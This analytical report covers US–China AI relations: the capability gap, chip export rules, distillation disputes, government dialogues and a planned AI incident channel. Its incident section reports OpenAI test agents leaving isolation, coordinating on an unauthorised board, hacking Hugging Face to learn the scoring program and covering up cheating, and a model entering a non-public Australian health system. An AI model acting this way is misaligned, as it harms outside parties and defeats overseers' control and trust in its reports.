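# US–China engagement on advanced AI: dialogue, coordinated slowdown and joint safety research, and what each has produced

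## The two countries, three kinds of engagement, and what counts as a result

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They compete over the technology, but in recent years they have also begun to engage with each other about its dangers. This engagement can take three forms: dialogue about AI and its risks, a coordinated slowdown of its development, and joint research on making it safe. All three have to work despite the countries' disputes over computer chips and copying.

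### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into a capability index. By that measure, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023. Chinese models have reached similar scores an average of seven months later, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

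The leading American AI companies are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* divides the Chinese companies into technology giants, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), and a handful of start-ups, such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Most of the Chinese companies release their best models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them on their own machines, while the leading American models are closed.

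Most estimates made in 2026 put the lag at four to nine months, and much of the spread comes from differences in what the testers measured. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested only hacking skills. Import AI (2026) reports that UK AISI found DeepSeek's model and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag may reach as much as nine months.

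A single release can make the gap between the two countries misleadingly appear closed. In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding. The conclusion Axios drew in its headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), was premature. When the UK and US government institutes tested the same model on cyber tasks, they found it well below the most recent frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

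Other reports put the gap much lower. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that it had "collapsed to 2.7%" by March, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives around 3 percent. The Stanford figure is based on Arena, a ranking in which users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The top American model scored 1,503 points and the top Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the lower score. But Arena's scale, like chess ratings, has an arbitrary zero point, so the percentage means very little. The 39-point difference is more meaningful, as it implies that voters prefer the stronger model about 56 times in 100. Ordinary users can therefore barely tell the two apart, which is compatible with a half-year lag on hard tasks.

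The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times more on computing than the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined. Given that difference, the gap between the two countries' models is surprisingly small. American officials and companies attribute this largely to leaks of chips and of model outputs, which are the subjects of the two main disputes between the countries.

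The Treasury leads on engagement with China in Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is the chief American official for relations with China, and he has met Vice Premier He Lifeng to set up a dialogue on AI, according to a Bloomberg report in Mint. The Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick, administers the chip rules, though the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the latest one. All of them answer to President Donald Trump, whose administration has officially called AI "super intelligence" (SI) since September 2026. Congress may soon have a larger role. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes a bill that would let it block chip licences for China, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. In Beijing, President Xi Jinping speaks on AI at the summits, He Lifeng handles the talks, and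 the government decides which American chips Chinese companies may import. Companies build the frontier models in both countries, so a promise between the two governments affects a laboratory only if one of them turns it into an order.

### Export controls and the chip rule of November 2026

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which developers measure in FLOP (floating-point operations). Frontier models need so much that their developers depend on specialised chips, especially from the American company Nvidia. In 2022 the United States began restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. It also blocks exports of the machines used to make such chips.

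In December 2025, Trump loosened the chip controls for Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the change into effect the next month. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that the bureau would judge each licence application on its merits instead of presuming that it would refuse. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: shipments to China may not exceed half of what the maker ships to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, buyers must follow screening procedures, and chips that pass through the United States on their way to China carry a 25% tariff.

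Far fewer US chips seem to have reached China than Washington approved. From December 2025 through May 2026 the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, including 150,000 to Tencent, according to the congressional figures in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). But Beijing restricted imports because it wants its companies to use domestic processors. Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had obtained some 10,000 each. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it no longer ships these chips to China. The announcement came during the eleven days between chief executive Jensen Huang's resignation and his reinstatement. He had resigned over a relationship with a woman whom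 US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence, an allegation China rejects.

Chinese developers could also rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, especially in Malaysia, or smuggle them. Renting was legal because BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing power, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that renting supplies about 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggling about 22%, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

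BIS released a rule restricting this renting on 16 November 2026, effective three days later. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere needs a US licence if they know that the centre gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its calculations. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the threshold at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The rule also covers chips already in place, so data centres that were serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 2027, to get a licence or stop. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless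 the end user has its headquarters in the United States and the parties file monthly reports.

How much the rule will affect Chinese developers depends on enforcement. The rule exempts computing that serves only commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed. Alibaba and ByteDance run businesses of that kind and also build advanced models. Only eight American export-control officers worked abroad in 2025. Mint reports that the number should reach 20 by the end of 2026, but that people in the industry expect some small operators to smuggle their chips into China once they can no longer rent them out.

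China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over new US restrictions on AI chips two days before Xi hosted Trump in Shenzhen (The Straits Times, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). Americans disagree among themselves about the controls. Huang argues that banning sales drives China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replies that China will build one anyway and that sales only help it in the meantime (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). Because Beijing resents the controls so much, the US could also offer to ease them in exchange for Chinese cooperation on safety.

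### The distillation dispute

The second leak is from the models themselves, through distillation, in which a developer sends a large number of prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The weaker model gains part of the stronger one's ability at a fraction of the original cost. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of "large-scale distillation attacks" on American models. It is an interested party, since it sells such models and campaigns for tighter controls. Moonshot is accused of both distilling American models and training on restricted chips in third countries. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that China's embassy called these accusations entirely unfounded.

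How much distillation contributes is uncertain. Heffernan also cites an Institute for Progress analysis, which found that a 16-fold advantage in training compute should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts this lead roughly in half. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives similar estimates, with a lead of six to seven months now and 13 to 14 if Chinese laboratories could not follow American ones, but it attributes the difference to more than distillation. A follower can also adopt efficiency gains that the leader has already proven, buy similar training data more cheaply, read researchers' blog posts, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk calls the whole effect "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves effort by riding close behind another. Its reading is safer, because a gap half as wide as the difference in computing would predict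 shows that something helps the follower, but not how much of that help is distillation.

### Three forms of engagement

Dialogue means talks about AI and its risks. It is official (Track 1) when serving officials speak for their governments, and unofficial (Track 2) when the participants are researchers, former officials or company staff, who cannot bind a government. Talks that serving officials attend in a private capacity are usually called Track 1.5. A coordinated slowdown means that both countries limit the pace or scale of AI development, each on condition that the other does. Joint safety research is work on making AI safe in which people or institutions from both countries produce a shared result, such as a paper, a test or a piece of software.

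The three kinds of engagement are easy to confuse. If American and Chinese officials met and showed each other how they test models for dangerous abilities, that would be dialogue, however technical, because each side would be describing work it had already done. If they went on to run one test on the same model and published the findings, that would be joint research. The assessment of Kimi K3 has this form, with a common set of tests and a common report, but the institutes behind it are American and British, and China supplied only the model.

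Suppose that an American and a Chinese company both halt a training run in the same month, each because of an alarm in its own laboratory. Development slows in both countries, but this is not a coordinated slowdown, because neither company stopped in response to the other and either could start again without breaking an agreement. ChinaTalk's argument about drafting suggests a harder case. If American companies held back each new model for six extra months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and might slow down as a result. The American delay would then have caused the Chinese slowdown. This does not count as a coordinated slowdown either, since China would have accepted no limit and would be free to speed up as soon as it found another way to do so.

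### Four grades of result

Governments tend to announce meetings, promises and policy changes in much the same tone. To distinguish them, this report uses its own scale to give every result in the following sections one of four grades.

The lowest grade of result is a meeting. The second is an agreed text, meaning wording that both sides have accepted. A readout, which is one government's published account of a meeting, does not qualify because the other government's account may differ. The third grade is a mechanism in use, such as a hotline, working group or inspection scheme. A hotline that exists only in a communiqué counts only as an agreed text. The highest grade is a change in conduct, where a government or company does something it would not otherwise have done, or refrains from something it would have done.

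The trade truce between the two countries shows how the grades apply outside AI. Trump and Xi held a meeting in Busan, South Korea, in 2025. They agreed to a truce that now runs until January 2027, which is at least close to a text. American officials later complained to He Lifeng in a video call that Chinese shipments of rare-earth magnets were too slow and too small, so there is a working channel for disputes. Conduct changed unevenly, as tariffs came down but the magnets remain in dispute. Another part of the bargain was unwritten. *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (The Business Times, 2026) describes a "tacit understanding" that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions as long as China's critical minerals kept flowing. When the November chip rule appeared, China's Foreign Ministry said it ran counter to the consensus between the two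 sides, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did because there is no agreed wording to check.

The top grade is also the hardest to establish, because conduct that matches a promise may have been planned anyway. This is the attribution problem. If the two governments had signed a pledge in January 2026 to keep the H200 chip out of Chinese data centres, the small number of deliveries by the autumn would have looked like compliance. But there was no such pledge, and there are several other explanations: Beijing restricted imports to protect its own chipmakers, Nvidia stopped shipping for reasons it has not given, and Bessent speaks of a "paucity of orders" from China in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

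Timing sometimes helps to separate the causes. The tacit understanding seemed to hold for about a year, during which Washington brought in no sweeping new chip restrictions. The flow of minerals could explain that restraint, but so could Huang, who was the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls that year and kept defeating Washington's advocates of tighter rules. The restraint ended within days of his resignation. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy at the National Security Council under President Joe Biden, concluded that the Huang affair had driven the new rule, VOA reports. American officials had also been complaining about the magnets that month, so the bargain may have been failing anyway, but the sequence makes it doubtful that the minerals alone had held Washington back.

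## Official talks between the two governments, 2023 to 2026

The two governments have twice set up an official dialogue on AI. Diplomats and security officials ran the first, which began under Biden and met once, in Geneva in May 2024. Finance and trade officials run its successor, which Trump and Xi agreed to in May 2026. It met in New York that September, and no later session is confirmed.

| Meeting | Who led | Outcome on AI | Grade |
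|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Biden and Xi | Both sides announce government talks | Meeting |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center; Yang Tao | Separate readouts, no date for a second round | Meeting |
| Busan, October 2025 | Trump and Xi | Xi names AI as a field for cooperation | Meeting |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | Both sides announce a new dialogue | Meeting |
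| New York, September 2026 | Bessent and He Lifeng | First session of the new dialogue | Meeting |
| Washington, September 2026 | Trump and Xi | Dialogue and incident channel, in nearly matching words | Agreed text |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Human control of AI, in differing accounts | Meeting |

### Woodside and Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed to start talks on AI when they met in Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. The White House said afterwards that the leaders saw a need to address the risks of advanced AI through talks between the governments. Beijing listed an AI dialogue among several points of agreement, along with a working group on narcotics. Neither side named a date, an agenda or a lead agency.

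The delegations met six months later, on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese delegation. Before the talks, SecurityWeek described them as an opening exchange of views and reported that China wanted to discuss AI's risks and global governance.

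The American officials wanted to discuss only risk. They told reporters beforehand that they were not offering joint research and would not negotiate over restrictions on technology exports. China wanted to discuss those restrictions, and it wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. Both governments called the talks constructive in their readouts, but the Americans also said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had protested against American "suppression" of their AI industry. The delegations issued no joint statement.

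A second round seemed likely for a while. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, discussed one with Foreign Minister Wang Yi in Beijing in August 2024, but it had not happened when Biden left office in January 2025. The make-up of the delegations may be one reason. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) link the stall at Geneva to how political and technical participants came together there, and they want each side to pair senior officials with real technical experts.

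That can only be part of the explanation, since either government could have sent different people the next time. The disagreement over the agenda was harder to fix. Neither side had much reason to return while China wanted to use the talks to air its main grievance and the Americans refused to discuss it. The American election then left Beijing unsure whom it would be dealing with. The talks had stalled, but in Lima in November 2024 the two presidents did agree on one point, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

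### Busan and Beijing

AI was a minor subject when Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October 2025, and neither side announced talks on it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) is a list of trade commitments, such as Chinese promises to stop the flow of fentanyl ingredients, lift controls on rare earths and end retaliation against American chipmakers. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about chips. In the Chinese readout, Xi named AI among the fields where the two countries could cooperate, along with telephone fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases.

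After Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, both governments said they would hold talks on AI. Bessent counted coming talks on "AI protocols" among the trip's three most important achievements, along with those on trade and investment, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Beijing confirmed the talks on 19 May. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun as saying that the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue, and that the countries should work together to promote AI and govern it better.

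"Protocols" suggests rules of some kind, whereas Guo spoke of development first and governance second. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) notes that both governments worry about terrorists and criminal gangs using AI, and this seems to have been where their concerns overlapped. It is an easier subject to start with than the two countries' use of AI against each other, which the Americans had complained about in Geneva.

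### New York and Washington

The two governments held the first meeting of the new dialogue in New York on 20 September 2026, during the eighth round of trade talks between Bessent and He Lifeng. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Bessent concentrated on setting up a channel for AI incidents. Bessent called the meeting "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026).

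Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that on 24 September a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson, after listing tariff cuts, a trade council, an investment council and an extension of the truce, said the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism. Wallstreetcn's Chinese-language report on the same briefing, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, adds that Bessent and He held the dialogue as the leads for their countries.

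New York was the first round only of the talks held under the trade mechanism. Fudan University, in its account of the dialogue, counts Geneva as the first round. Calling New York the second round would have tied it to the Biden-era agenda and to the foreign ministry, which had run the earlier talks. The ministry also said that follow-up would stay within the trade mechanism, so the arrangement was not just a matter of that week's schedule.

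Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, where the leaders agreed to the steps their negotiators had prepared: formally setting up the dialogue, holding another exchange in the autumn and creating the incident channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw some value in the new working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating.

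Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, suggests that the September results may be close to the most the two governments can agree on. He reasons that China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up. It therefore has little interest in rules that would keep it behind, and the United States has little reason to accept rules that would help China close the gap.

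### The September texts compared

The White House published its fact sheet late on Friday, 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own list of eight results the next day, with AI seventh. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two passages on AI one after the other. Both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and mention a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The wording is so close that negotiators must have worked on it together. The Washington result earns the second grade, even though each side published it separately, because the two governments put their names to the same text apart from a few words.

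The most visible difference is the name. The American text refers to a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The White House claimed that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it.

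Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this. Its foreign ministry said that it "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Some reports went further, including NDTV's *$30-Billion Tariff Cut, AI Dialogue*, a Reuters story, which said that Beijing valued the American use of the term. The quoted statement is less favorable and does not adopt the term, and the Chinese readout from Shenzhen two months later still referred to artificial intelligence.

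The name should not change what the dialogue covers, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. But elsewhere the term means AI far more capable than humans in every field, and no such system is known to exist, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that it did not involve super intelligence. Chinese officials would find that difficult to argue, because China's own text refers to "AI incidents".

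The texts also differ on timing. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government expected it "in November 2026". Only the American wording allowed for an October session. No such session is on record, so the difference had no practical effect. Under both versions, the latest possible date was 30 November.

Whether the two governments kept the promise depends largely on what counts as an exchange. The Korea Times took the American sentence to refer to the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. On that reading, the two presidents kept the promise by talking about AI for part of an hour on 19 November. If the exchange had to be a session of the dialogue itself, attended by He and Bessent or their staff, it is uncertain whether anyone kept the promise.

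The two governments also describe the dialogue's status differently. According to the White House, the two countries "established" it, whereas in the Chinese text they "agree on the establishment" of it. The Chinese wording fits the facts better, because two months after the summit neither government had published the dialogue's membership or a timetable.

### What follows from giving AI to trade officials

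The trade channel's main advantage is that its members keep meeting. They had reached their eighth round by September and also talk by video, while the Geneva delegations never met again. He Lifeng and Bessent have direct access to their presidents, so decisions made in the talks can become policy within days, as happened between New York and Washington.

The drawback is that the same talks now cover AI safety, chips and tariffs. MacCarthy and Schonander had advised against this in July. They want a modest exchange of technical practice on shared dangers, such as cyberattacks, help with building weapons, and unreliable systems, and they would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. Trade negotiators cannot easily exclude export controls, which are among the subjects they meet to discuss. He Lifeng held a video call with Bessent and the US Trade Representative,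 Jamieson Greer, on 6 November. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) records China's "serious concern" over recent American restrictions but does not mention AI, although the next exchange was due that month.

The rule against renting chips abroad, which Bessent's own department had helped to write, followed ten days later. Bessent therefore asks He Lifeng for cooperation on AI safety while also helping to write the limits on Chinese AI. He can offer to ease those limits in return for cooperation, but China can also easily protest each new chip rule by letting the AI talks lapse. If the trade truce ends on 10 January 2027 without a successor, the AI dialogue will lose the forum that hosts it.

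Another weakness is a lack of expertise. Neither Bessent nor He has a staff that evaluates models, and the American government's testers work for CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. Neither man commands military forces either. The result that Bessent praised most after Shenzhen concerned military decisions, but the defence ministries would have to write and carry out any detailed rules on that subject. The two militaries are negotiating a separate memorandum on crisis communication, which the Chinese government mentioned in September below its eight points.

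Trump and Xi chartered the Board of Trade, a joint body for managing trade in goods that are not sensitive, at the same Beijing summit that produced the AI dialogue. The White House said that the board began operating in September, and its officials held their first meeting, by video, on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. An agricultural working group was to follow. The board was operating within six months, while the AI dialogue had one confirmed session. Since the same two governments were negotiating both through the same channel, the subject seems to be the obstacle. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, said in Shenzhen that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chips.

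### Shenzhen and the exchange that nobody confirmed

At a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out what he wanted from the Shenzhen talks. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner but did not respond to Bessent's aims for the talks. Phoenix Television's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that Xie called for more cooperation in trade, technology and culture and said that the future was bright but the road winding.

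Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, three days after the chip rule. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to the Chinese readout in Global Times (2026). The readout did not mention the chip restrictions, even though the Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures two days earlier. Beijing evidently did not want the dispute to disrupt the summit, which is mild evidence that it can keep AI safety separate from the chip dispute when the leaders want to.

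Bessent gave the American account the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Xi's sentence is broader and vaguer, covering all AI without mentioning the military. The two accounts are compatible, but they do not amount to an agreed text. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had yet explained how the understanding would work.

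A stronger claim about Shenzhen, that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, should not count as a result. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports the agreement, but BigGo is an aggregator and gives no source for the phrase, which appears in neither the Chinese readout nor Bessent's interviews. A journalist may have based it on Trump's remark to Fox News, relayed in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, that he and Xi both want regulations. That remark does not show that they agreed on any particular rule.

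It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news group UDN, states that the two sides had formally confirmed a session for 27 November and that their teams had already held several rounds of preparation on the agenda and participants. No other outlet seems to have given that date, and no news report in English or Chinese appears to confirm that the officials met that day. UDN's source may have been imprecise, since the report also says the two sides had agreed in September to meet again in the fourth quarter, while both governments' texts name November.

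Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), which the Chinese business outlet published on 24 November, still described the next dialogue as set for that month. This suggests that Caixin's editors did not count the Shenzhen summit as the promised dialogue, though they may have reused wording from September. The essay itself, by Gilad Abiri, proposes that the talks cover what developers must do before they release a system.

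Neither government has said publicly that the November exchange took place, which is some evidence that it did not. Bessent spoke to the press immediately after the New York talks, the Commerce Ministry followed within four days, and both governments would have had reason to publicize that they had kept a promise. But officials could have met by video at a lower level without announcing it, so the exchange is unconfirmed so far and this report does not grade it.

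Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than four weeks before the trade truce runs out. Neither the Chinese readout from Shenzhen nor Bessent's account gave a date for another session of the AI dialogue before then. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that these summits should be judged by whether officials turn their agreements into working arrangements, so that the presidents don't have to step into every dispute. By that standard, a meeting in Miami that only repeated the September text would add little.

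### Declarations with other countries

The two governments have also endorsed several texts on AI alongside other countries. None of them is binding, and most contain little that American or Chinese officials would have to act on.

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, two weeks before the Woodside summit, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. They signed it at the first global summit on AI safety, to which Britain had invited China over the objections of some British politicians. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm, deliberate or unintentional, and that countries should work together on such risks. The declaration remains the clearest statement about frontier models that both governments have signed.

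In 2024 the United States and China each sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on AI and supported the other's. The American resolution, adopted on 21 March, calls for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and had more than 120 co-sponsors, including China. The Chinese one, adopted on 1 July, is about helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, and the United States joined more than 140 co-sponsors. Both passed without a vote, and neither covers military uses.

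In their UN resolutions, the United States sought to make its vocabulary of safety the common one, and China sought wide access to the technology. China's resolution calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which fits its complaint about export controls. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so the United States could support this wording and keep the controls.

Agreement broke down at the Paris summit in February 2025, soon after Trump returned to office. China signed the closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI along with about 60 others, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech there against excessive regulation and partnerships with authoritarian governments. The American refusal had little to do with the risks discussed at Bletchley, which the Paris statement barely mentions.

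In February 2026, both countries endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, along with more than 80 other countries and organisations. The declaration calls for secure and trustworthy AI, but it relies on voluntary measures and focuses mostly on access to AI and economic growth. That made it easy for the Trump administration to sign. Its delegate, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that the United States totally rejects global governance of AI.

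## The channel for reporting AI incidents

An incident channel is a standing line that one government can use to warn or question the other about a serious event involving an AI system. Trump and Xi agreed to create one at their Washington summit in September 2026. By early December, neither government had announced that the channel was open, and they had not publicly settled most of the details it would need to be useful.

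### What the two governments have agreed

The September text covers the channel in one sentence. Bessent had made the idea public a few days before the summit, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the Americans had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. The final text leaves out that limit and sets no other.

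Most of the later detail comes from Bessent's speech in New York on 10 November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that he described a direct channel for each government to quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he said the dialogue had begun but the two countries were still "establishing" the channel.

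The Shenzhen summit nine days later does not seem to have changed this. Neither government has named an office to run the channel or reported a test message or an alert, so the channel is still only an agreed text.

### What remains unsettled

Nobody has said publicly what counts as an "incident". The investor Stephen Wu asks in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether the term would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a design proposal, gives three examples: an autonomous system that malfunctions, criminals who steal a frontier model and spread copies of it, and a compromised AI system that attacks critical infrastructure in several countries.

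A better threshold for this channel than the amount of harm would be how easily the other side could misread the event. An AI agent that quietly reads files in a foreign ministry may do no damage, but it looks like espionage. A chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice does real harm, but no government would mistake that for an attack. Judging events by how easily they could be misread would include some minor accidents that the original American proposal, with its test of national security, might have left out.

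Bessent's phrase about each country's own models would require the two governments to decide whether the misuse of a Chinese open-weight model abroad counts as China's incident. American companies run their best models on computers they control, so they can see at least some of what goes wrong. Chinese developers often can't do the same for their open-weight models, because other people can download them and run them elsewhere. If a criminal in a third country used his own copy of a DeepSeek model to attack an American hospital, DeepSeek would have no record of it and Beijing would have nothing to report.

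It is also unclear whether the channel covers a government's own use of AI. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, citing an analysis in *The National Interest*, describes an episode on 26 September, the day after the White House published the September text. An intelligence report prepared with AI wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship before senior officials found the mistake. Washington seems very unlikely to volunteer such an error to Beijing, since the alert would also reveal how it watches Chinese shipping.

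Who would staff the line depends on these choices. The Treasury could handle a market crash, but an intrusion needs people who can read computer logs at any hour. The public texts contain nothing on what each side must disclose, how soon, or what the recipient should then do. The American government is unlikely to accept strict duties on any of this. Stan reports that Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, repeated his objection to global governance after the September summit. Alerts will probably be at the sender's discretion, at least at first.

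### Why an accident can look like an attack

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

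There is disagreement about how independently the agents acted. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* sees little evidence that they acted of their own volition, but accepts that they communicated secretly, violated instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating. The distinction would hardly matter to a government whose systems were hacked. Its investigators would find hundreds of programs working together and concealing what they did, which is also what they would expect from a well-organised state operation. The evidence that it was an accident would be in the developer's records.

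OpenAI needed time to find that evidence. The attack began on 11 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, an American official could have honestly denied an attack for those nine days but could not have explained what had happened.

Christopher LaRoche discusses this danger in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (November 2026). According to The Straits Times, he calls an AI hotline "a step in the right direction" but says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Nine days might also be far too long. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from American and Chinese security experts that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command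 network, each government could have only minutes to judge whether the other had attacked.

### How an alert would travel

Suppose that an American company is training an agent to do research online, and the agent gets into the non-public part of a Chinese province's health statistics system. A very similar incident happened in Australia. EconoTimes reports that during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. (Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme.) OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records. The model entered the system on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident. The hypothetical Chinese case can use the same dates.

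The company first has to notice an incident, which in the Australian case took at least 44 days and perhaps as many as 74. During that time a channel between the governments would have been useless, because nobody in Washington could have known there was anything to report.

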